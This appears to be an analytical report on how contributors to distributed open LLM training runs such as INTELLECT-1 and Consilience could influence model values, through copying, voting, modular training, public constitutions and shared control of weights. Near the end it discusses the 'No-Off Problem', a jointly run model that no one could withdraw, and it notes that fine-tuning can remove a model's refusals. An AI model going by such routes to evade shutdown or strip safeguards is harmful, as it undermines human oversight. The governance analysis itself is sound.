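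Contributors' choice of run also gives them influence only if the coordinators can't easily replace the computing power they lose. For example, two runs might have ten nodes each, one training mostly on mathematics and the other on many languages. If four nodes move from the first to the second, the mathematics run has 40% less computing power and the language run has 40% more. The contributors would have changed how much computing power each model gets, but not what it is learning. If both coordinators could rent as many GPUs as they wanted, even this effect would disappear.

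Nous Research designed Psyche to coordinate several runs at once, which is the technical part of such a market. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous announced several models in parallel, but it chose them all itself. Suppliers could have influenced these experiments only by choosing among Nous's data mixes, and there is no sign that Nous let them choose.

defi-kai lists Ambient, Pluralis, Gensyn, Templar and Macrocosmos as competing coordinators, though only the last two were fully live at the time. A supplier's hardware could narrow the choice further. In May 2025, someone with a few gaming GPUs could join INTELLECT-2, which trained on mathematics and code, but could not meet Consilience's hardware requirement, even if they preferred its aim of representing humanity's creative output.

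A published plan is useful only if the coordinator keeps to it. Suppliers who chose Consilience because it avoided specialised benchmark data saw Nous move to smaller models trained on that kind of data. If coordinators pay for GPUs, many suppliers will sensibly choose the highest bidder. Payment could attract far more computing power but make suppliers' choices a poorer guide to the values they want models to have.

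### What it costs to make a different model

A contributor does not need the consent of other contributors or a coordinator to copy a model. INTELLECT-1 is the easiest of these models to remake, because Prime Intellect published the training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights and code.

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model of this kind is six operations per parameter per token. For INTELLECT-1, this gives

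$$C = 6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}.$$

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format normally used for training. INTELLECT-1's GPUs achieved 36% to 41% of their peak. At 38%, the time required is

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{22}}{0.38 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 44{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

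At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, repeating the pretraining would therefore cost about $89,000 to $133,000. Having all the GPUs in one place could save around a tenth, since the nodes reached 43% utilization when they did not have to communicate. But the formula omits some of the computation needed for long texts, and crashes and pauses would add to the bill. An upper limit is 113,000 GPU-hours, which the contributors' machines could have supplied if all of them had run for the full 42 days.

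A dissenter can save most of this money by starting from the published files:

| Change | H100-hours | Cost at $2 to $3 an hour | Time on one node of eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pretraining with other text | 44,000 | $89,000–$133,000 | 231 days |
| Replace the last fifth, starting from the checkpoint before the cool-down | 8,900 | $18,000–$27,000 | 46 days |
| Repeat the best fine-tuning run with other examples | 320 | $640–$960 | 40 hours |

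The fine-tuning estimate assumes three passes over 2.4 billion tokens at the same efficiency. It covers only one attempt, but the INTELLECT-1 team needed 16. Sixteen runs of that size would cost about $10,000 to $15,000, not counting the preference training and merging that followed. None of these figures includes salaries or the cost of collecting new data.

A contributor that had lent a node for the whole of INTELLECT-1 could thus have used about the same amount of computing to redo the final part of the model's training on different text. Arcee, for instance, gave 8,200 GPU-hours, nearly enough to redo the last fifth. Two days on the node would have been enough to fine-tune the model.

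### What fine-tuning can and cannot undo

Fine-tuning is most effective at changing a model's style and the positions it takes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it removed political leanings, and Nous Research got a similar effect when it trained Qwen further to make Arete. A dissenter could probably also use it to change which requests INTELLECT-1-Instruct refuses, how formal it sounds and whether it gives its own view on a moral question.

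A short round of fine-tuning cannot make up for what pretraining left out. INTELLECT-1's best fine-tuning run processed less than 1% as many tokens as its pretraining. That much data can teach a model to answer politely in Swahili, but it cannot give the model the broad knowledge of the language that pretraining on a large share of Swahili text would have. A group that objected to Nous removing languages from Consilience would need to continue pretraining on text in those languages, which would cost much more than fine-tuning.

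Further training may also fail to remove a view from a model. The model can stop expressing the view on the questions in the new examples and still express it elsewhere. Google DeepMind found that a trait can survive the removal of the examples that show it. A dissenter who starts again from random weights avoids the old model's habits, but the replacement data will introduce new ones.

### Whether copying makes a vote unnecessary

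The case for relying on copying is quite strong. A vote produces one model, which the losing side has to accept. Copying lets one group make a model that rarely refuses and another make a cautious one, without either having to persuade the other. The right to copy is also fairer in one respect than giving compute contributors a vote, because it extends to people who cannot afford GPUs now but might raise a few hundred dollars later. A coordinator who knows that users can move to a rival version also has a reason to listen to complaints.

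Nous Research and Prime Intellect have both built on copies of other companies' models, and neither needed a vote at those companies to do so. Nous Research made its early Hermes models by retraining Meta's Llama, and it reported over 50 million downloads for the series when it announced Psyche. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 from Alibaba's model and INTELLECT-3 from Z.ai's.

Nous and Prime Intellect had investors and specialist staff. The compute for a fine-tuning run may cost less than a laptop, but somebody still has to write or select the examples, notice when training goes wrong and check whether the new values persist beyond the test questions. Prime Intellect's homepage now advertises paid help with much of this work, so fine-tuning takes less skill but still requires money.

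Copying a model also leaves the original unchanged. Most people use the version that a company hosts or recommends, and a dissenter's version starts with no users. Someone with a few GPUs who wants a popular assistant to discuss poverty more carefully gains little by making a private model that does so, because they would also need to attract users, which can be much harder than training.

Copying is even less useful to contributors who want to prevent some use of a model. If they think it should refuse to help with dangerous weapons, they can train a copy that refuses, but anyone can still use the original. A vote before release could change the original, but with open weights someone else could still train the refusals away. Only withholding the weights could prevent that, and it would also take away everyone's freedom to copy the model.

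The right to copy also covers only what the coordinator has already released. It can release one model and keep the next private, or release the weights without the data. Prime Intellect did not publish the exact mix of reinforcement-learning tasks for INTELLECT-3, so someone who copies the model can modify it but cannot reproduce its training exactly.

There is little evidence that contributors have copied and retrained INTELLECT-1 or Consilience. Both models were weak for their time, so most dissenters would have done better to start from another group's stronger open model. That suits someone who wants a different assistant for their own use, but it gives contributors no influence over the model that their own GPUs are training.

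## What a run would have to change to give contributors a say

Contributors can copy a finished model, but they can influence the one their GPUs are training only if the coordinator gives up some of its decisions. The coordinator could let them vote on the run's configuration, let them train on their own text, open the post-training rules to public input, or share control of the release. Researchers have built or tested versions of the last three. There appears to have been no binding vote on the configuration of a language-model run, although a vote would need the least new technology.

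### A binding vote on the configuration

The configuration names the starting weights, the datasets and their shares, and the settings. A vote on it binds the coordinator only if the run's software refuses to train on anything else. On a network like Psyche, this could work as follows:

1. Before launch, the coordinator and any sufficiently large group of members publish complete proposals, with the exact version and share of every dataset.
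2. The coordinator contract stores a hash of each proposal.
3. Members vote by a deadline, and the contract records the winner.
4. Every node's software compares its configuration and data files with the winning hash and refuses to start if they differ.
5. Between epochs, members can propose amendments. The contract switches to a new hash only after a vote in favour.

Psyche's contract already counts clients' reports of crashed machines, so counting votes would be a small addition. A vote would bind Nous Research only if the company could not replace the contract's code on its own. Release terms would also need an ordinary legal agreement, because a program cannot make anyone publish under a particular licence.

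Deciding how to count the votes is harder. Suppose a run has 14 nodes, as INTELLECT-1 did at its peak, and the coordinator supplies 5, a partner company 3, and six other contributors 1 each.

| Rule | Coordinator and partner | The other six | Who can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By compute (one vote per node) | 8 of 14 votes | 6 of 14 votes | the two large suppliers alone |
| By head (one vote per member) | 2 of 8 votes | 6 of 8 votes | the six small suppliers alone |
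| Majority of both | 8 nodes, 2 members | 6 nodes, 6 members | neither side alone |

How votes are weighted can decide the data mix. Suppose the members agree to set the share of program code at the median of their answers. The coordinator and its partner want 20%, and the other six want 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 0%. The median is 20% if answers are weighted by compute and 7.5% if each member counts equally.

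Counting votes by compute favours those who bear most of the cost. But in this example, whenever the coordinator and its partner agree, they get what they would have chosen without a vote. Counting by head lets suppliers of 43% of the computing power overrule suppliers of 57%, who might then leave. Under the double majority, a proposal needs 8 nodes and 5 members, which the coordinator could reach with four small suppliers and the partner with five. Deadlock would be more common, though, and would leave the existing plan in place, which helps whoever wrote it.

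Giving each member one vote also requires a way to tell members apart. One small supplier could register each of its eight GPUs as a separate member and hold 8 of 15 votes. If everyone did this, votes would in effect be allocated by compute. Checking identity documents would stop most of the cheating, but it would also end the anonymous entry that organizers of open runs advertise.

Allocating votes by compute stops contributors from gaining votes through false names, because each node counts only once, but they could still buy votes by renting more nodes. If the six small suppliers rented three more, they would have 9 votes against 8. At the $2 to $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $1,150 to $1,730 a day. Weighting votes by the GPU-hours already supplied would make a last-minute purchase less effective. However, nobody has supplied any before launch, and the launch vote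 is the most important one. That vote would have to depend on pledged compute, perhaps backed by a deposit that members lose if the machines never arrive.

Either rule could fail if few members vote. When Nous Research asked for feedback on its next training run, the post got no replies. If only one of the six small suppliers voted, the coordinator and its partner would win 2 to 1 even with one vote per member. A minimum turnout of five members would prevent that, but then any four members could block a decision by not voting.

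A small committee could study proposals more carefully than a large membership. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated a process in which citizens help revise a model's written rules and a deliberative body maintains them. The rules stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats in the deliberative body. This is encouraging, but the citizens were software, and a real run would still need a secure way to fill the seats, because someone who can create fake members could use them to elect the committee.

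Voters would also know little about what they were choosing. Nobody can read a trillion tokens, and a supplier who votes for "educational" web pages may not realise that the filter favours Wikipedia's style. Before the ballot, the coordinator could train a small model on each proposed mix, as Nous did with its six 4-billion-parameter models, and publish the models' answers to exams and value questions. Those answers would be much more informative than a list of dataset names, but small models don't always predict how a large one will behave, and whoever picked the questions could steer the vote.

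### Letting contributors train on their own text

Contributors could instead bring text they want the model to learn from, which DiLoCo's averaging would allow. A hospital might supply medical records and a publisher its archive, and neither would have to persuade a majority.

Take 14 equal workers again, and let one of them train on its own corpus while the other thirteen keep INTELLECT-1's main data mix. The corpus supplies 1/14, or 7.1%, of the tokens. FineWeb-Edu's share falls from 55% to

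$$55\% \times \frac{13}{14} \approx 51.1\%.$$

In a run of one trillion tokens, 7.1% is about 71 billion. A publisher with an archive of a billion tokens would have to repeat it 71 times, and the model would probably memorise parts of it.

A contributor's 7.1% share of the tokens could affect the model's values a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the rest of the text contains. If one token in a thousand of the shared mix concerned a particular religion, compared with one in ten of the contributor's corpus, the contributor would supply 88% of the training text about that religion. A corpus of web pages much like those already in the mix would change almost nothing. Post-training could also override either effect, since fine-tuning examples seem to shape a model's stances more directly.

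Training on contributors' private text conflicts with the checks that make open runs possible. INTELLECT-2 rejected work on unassigned problems, and Psyche's planned verification depends on a second machine repeating the same step, which it can't do without seeing the text. Covenant AI's test accepts any update that improves predictions on chosen text, so it would penalise contributors whose own text differs most from the chosen text, though they may have the most to add. Accepting text that nobody else can inspect also makes it easier for a malicious contributor to distort the model.

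### FlexOlmo's removable modules

A more promising design keeps each data owner's influence in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses this design, and its data owners never have to share their text or train at the same time.

The project starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a module, initially duplicated from part of the public model. The owner then trains the module on private text while the rest of the copy stays frozen. Because every module is trained alongside the same frozen model, the modules also work reasonably well together.

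A small program called a router selects the modules whose subjects best match each token, by comparing the token's internal representation with a list of numbers describing each module's subject. Adding a module involves adding its weights and putting its list of numbers in the router, and deleting both removes the module without retraining anything.

The full version combines the public module with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks:

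| | Public model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average over all task groups | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 41%, but the averages it lists give about 24%. Both are large gains. FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier method of combining separately trained models by about 10%. Shi and colleagues used a smaller version with four modules to measure how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart. An ordinary model of the same kind, trained on all the text together, averaged 51.5 against FlexOlmo's 47.8, but used twice the computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary model averaged 46.3.

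When the team removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks. The data owner can therefore withdraw its text from a running model, which no INTELLECT or Psyche contributor could do.

The design also suits distributed computing. The owners' machines don't exchange anything during training, so slow connections hardly matter. Training the public model took three days on 512 H100s, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the public model. At the same speed per GPU, training a module would take about ten days on one node of eight H100s, and probably somewhat more, because the owner also runs the public module. Someone who contributed one node to INTELLECT-1 could have trained a module on it.

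FlexOlmo has had only simulated data owners so far, since Shi and colleagues assembled all seven private collections themselves from text they could obtain. They also tried to extract the mathematics text from the finished model by giving it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents. They recovered 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them. Even a leak this small would matter to a hospital, and the team recommends adding formal privacy protection to modules trained on sensitive text.

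A module also gives its owner a say over only part of the model. Whoever assembles the model still picks the public base and decides which modules to admit. The router may rarely send a question about tax to a module about ethics, even if the module's owner thinks ethics is relevant. A later round of fine-tuning could give all the modules the same tone. None of the 31 tasks measures political or moral views. An owner cannot recall a module from people who have already downloaded it.

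### Public input on the rules for post-training

If post-training has the most influence over a model's values, a vote on post-training should affect those values more than a vote on web text. The best-known experiment of this kind used Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model revises its own answers to fit them and trains on the revisions. It then learns by reinforcement, with a model instead of people judging which of two answers better fits the principles. Because the principles are in ordinary language, people without technical training can propose changes.

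In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults to write such a constitution (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and all had some familiarity with generative AI. They voted on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes.

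The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and gave each statement s a score:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

A statement with 90% support in both groups has a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of 0.81. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one scores 0.36, although almost three-quarters of all voters agree with it, because the larger group had nearly two-thirds of the voters. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

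The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
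|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 points | 8 ± 9 points |
| Social bias | lower in all nine categories | higher in all nine categories |
| Balance between political groups | no measurable difference | no measurable difference |

The public's model was as capable as the other model and less prone to stereotypes, and it more often explained the scientific consensus where the other declined to answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it gave the evidence that the landing was real. Its political leaning did not measurably change. This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less useful, although the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

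*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. The group score partly answers this, because a majority in one group could not outvote the other. But the score protects minorities only by excluding principles they reject, without adding their own. It doesn't protect small minorities within either group. The researchers also had a lot of influence, since they wrote the 21 opening statements, discarded three-quarters of the submissions, set the cut-off and merged similar ideas.

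Two years later, OpenAI tried a broader consultation, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 difficult prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

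A vote would matter most on those subjects, but OpenAI made the decisions. Its staff turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without checking the final wording with the participants. OpenAI reported changes to the document but no measured change in a trained model, so the exercise's effect on model behaviour is unknown.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to something a distributed run could use directly. It asked the same participants to write and weigh criteria for a good answer to each prompt. After cleaning, the collection had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They matched a single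 person's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

The criteria have the same form as the rubrics on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, so a coordinator could package them as an RL environment and reward the model for meeting them. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria only to compare existing models. They also had to choose how much the number of raters should affect a criterion's weight, and a different formula would produce a different reward from the same opinions. In the full version, the weight is the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 therefore gets a weight of 16, only twice the weight of one that a single person rates at 8.

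Some of the opinions also can't be combined. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. A shorter version of the collection keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views.

Beltoft and colleagues propose recording such conflicts instead of settling them. Their constitution would mark a provision as contested if disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and comes from a recognisable group. The minority's wording would stay in the document with the same standing as the majority's. A model could then present both positions, switch between them in different settings or refer the question to a person. This would give a losing group much more than an ordinary vote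 does, but the training would still need a default version, which most users would get.

### Several keys for one release

Even if contributors had voted on the data and the public had written the constitution, a coordinator could still release a different version of the model or none at all. To prevent this, a run could divide control of the release among its members. Cryptocurrency groups commonly use accounts that require several people's signatures for any action. A run with eight members could require five signatures to upgrade the contract or publish a checkpoint. In the 14-node example, the coordinator and its partner would need signatures from three of the small suppliers.

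A low signature threshold lets a few members act for everyone, but with a high one, a few lost keys or stubborn members can block a necessary repair. A run could set different thresholds for different actions, such as two signatures to pause and five to resume.

However, signatures would control only the official release. In INTELLECT-1 and on Psyche, every node had a full copy of the model, so any contributor could have published it without permission. Real joint control would require a design in which nobody holds all the weights.

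### Weights that no participant holds whole

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes giving contributors part-ownership of a model in proportion to the computing they supply. The model would stay divided among their machines, and users would need credentials from the owners. Long argues that volunteers alone cannot supply enough computing for the largest models, and that suppliers cannot earn an income from a model that anyone can download. Long works at Pluralis, a research company that has since built part of this design.

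A language model is easy to divide among machines because its layers process text in sequence. One machine can hold the first few layers, the next machine the following few, and so on. Preventing a contributor from assembling the whole model is harder, because someone could take part repeatedly under different names and save a different piece each time.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by regularly changing the pieces in ways that cancel out. If V is the last matrix of weights in one piece and U the first in the next, the two machines multiply V by a random matrix T and U by its inverse:

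$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

For example, if V and U are the single numbers 6 and 0.5, their product is 3. Multiplying V by T = 2 and dividing U by it gives 12 and 0.25, whose product is still 3. Later, doing the same with T = 5 gives 60 and 0.05, and the product is again 3. Someone who saved the 12 from the first period and multiplied it by the 0.05 from the second would get 0.6 instead of 3. The machines discard each T after use, and newcomers must wait two periods before joining, so a returning attacker can't learn how the pieces fit together.

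Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a complete model. Let p be the attacker's share of all nodes, R the number of copies of each piece, S the number of pieces and T the number of periods. Without the changes, the chance is roughly (pRT)^S. With them, it is about

$$(T-2)(3pR)^S.$$

Suppose an attacker controls one in every thousand nodes, and the network keeps ten copies of each of eight pieces. If the pieces never changed, the attacker would probably have all eight after 100 periods. Because the pieces do change, the chance is less than one in ten billion.

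The team tested the method on two small models, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes to the pieces, the models predicted text as well as before. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds made the models about 3% slower to use, and the changes added 1.6% to training time. The team also tried to repair a mismatched set of pieces with further training, which took at least 60% as many tokens as training a new model. Both models were far smaller than INTELLECT-1, and the estimate assumes that no group controls much of the network. In the 14-node example, which has two copies of each of seven pieces, the coordinator and its partner could cover every piece with their eight nodes.

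This kind of control would also take away contributors' best existing way to get a model with different values, because it is designed to stop them from copying and retraining the model. Long sees an advantage in that, because a single user couldn't remove the model's safeguards. Changes would have to go through the owners' joint procedures, but Long doesn't specify a voting system and expects suppliers with more computing power to keep more influence.

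The greatest worry is that nobody could withdraw such a model, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its own servers, but a jointly run model keeps working as long as enough machines keep a complete set of its pieces online. The machines' owners earn money from the model, which gives them a reason to stay connected, and others could replace any who leave. In an emergency, outsiders might spoil the model's training by sending bad updates, but better checks on contributors' work would prevent this.

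Publishing weights openly is also irreversible, since Prime Intellect couldn't withdraw INTELLECT-1 from people who have downloaded it. But a protocol model could keep growing, with income to pay for more machines and no operator whom a court or a worried public could ask to stop. A low threshold for pausing would help if it were part of the software from the start. A minority of owners would have to be able to pause the model even when most owners objected, and investors may not accept a minority veto over everyone's income.

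### Whether supplying GPUs is a good reason to decide

These changes assume that contributors should have a say, but supplying GPUs is a weak reason for authority over a model's values. Someone who lent eight GPUs for six weeks has less at stake than the people the model advises, refuses, describes or replaces at work, most of whom could never afford to do the same.

Beltoft and colleagues take this view of national models, using Denmark as their example. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they hold that a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. By that standard, a vote among INTELLECT-1's roughly 30 compute providers would hardly have made the model more legitimate, because they could easily have agreed on values that most people reject.

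A coordinator knows which machines took part in a run, but it is hard to say who counts as affected by a model that anyone can download, and harder still to hold a vote among them. Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs the procedure makes choices about membership that nobody has yet authorised. Contributors are at least a definite group, and giving them a limited check on the coordinator may be better than having no check at all.

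Contributors also have a moral interest in what a run produces, because donating computing power makes them partly responsible for the result. They can reasonably ask not to help build something they think harmful. That gives them a strong claim to know the plan in advance, hold the coordinator to it and leave if it changes, but a much weaker claim to choose values for everyone else.

The two claims suggest different powers. Contributors could approve the budget, the length of training and any major change to the published plan, since they bear the cost. A panel drawn from the public could decide what goes in the constitution, as in Collective Constitutional AI, and the coordinator could commit in advance to training on it. A specialised model would need a different panel. Patients and doctors, for example, have a better claim to influence a medical model than a random sample of the population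 does.

### The case for a single coordinator

A coordinator that decides alone can produce a more coherent model, because data, rewards and settings affect each other. Members might vote for a mathematics curriculum, a short run and a poetic style without noticing that the three don't fit together. The coordinator can also act quickly. When Consilience's loss jumped, Nous Research went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the optimiser. If INTELLECT-1 had paused for a week to vote on a repair, its 112 GPUs would have sat idle for about 18,800 GPU-hours, worth $38,000 to $56,000 at the rental prices above.

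Members could avoid most of that delay by authorising the coordinator to pause the run, restore a checkpoint or change the learning rate at any time, and voting only on the data, the objective and the release. They could also choose between complete plans that the technical team has tested, instead of voting on each part. The coordinator would still have considerable power, because it would decide which plans reached the ballot and what counted as an emergency. A record of every intervention would let members object afterwards, and remove the operator if the rules allowed it.

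Someone also has to take responsibility for the finished model. Under the EU's AI Act, that is the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as the entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. When a consortium builds a model, the provider under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is usually either the coordinator or the whole group, depending on the contracts and circumstances, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

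Prime Intellect is almost certainly the provider of the INTELLECT models that fall under these rules, because it developed them and released them under its own name. Nous Research is probably the provider of Consilience, although the Psyche Foundation holds the checkpoints. Hosting the files doesn't make Hugging Face a provider, and nothing in the definition suggests that lending GPUs would make a contributor one.

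The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²², so it probably falls below the line. Consilience passed it, even though Nous stopped early:

$$6 \times (40 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{23}.$$

Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to publish a summary of the training content and follow a copyright policy, even if the model is open-source. If contributors trained on private data, the coordinator would have to describe text it may never have seen and answer for its copyright status. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, order the recall of a model. A network might be unable to carry out a recall if nobody can switch off its model.

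These rules are less likely to affect dissenters who retrain a copy of the model, because they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Replacing the last fifth of a pretraining run would use less than that.

A single legal body can hold legal responsibility while its members vote on what it does, as shareholders and members of cooperatives and clubs do. Contributors could form an association, name it as the provider in their contracts and elect directors with the power to refuse an unlawful instruction. But the association would need staff to write the documentation and money to pay a fine. A binding vote might also make its members look more like partners in developing the model than suppliers to it. A contributor with one node may prefer to lend the GPUs and leave the decisions and liability to Prime Intellect.
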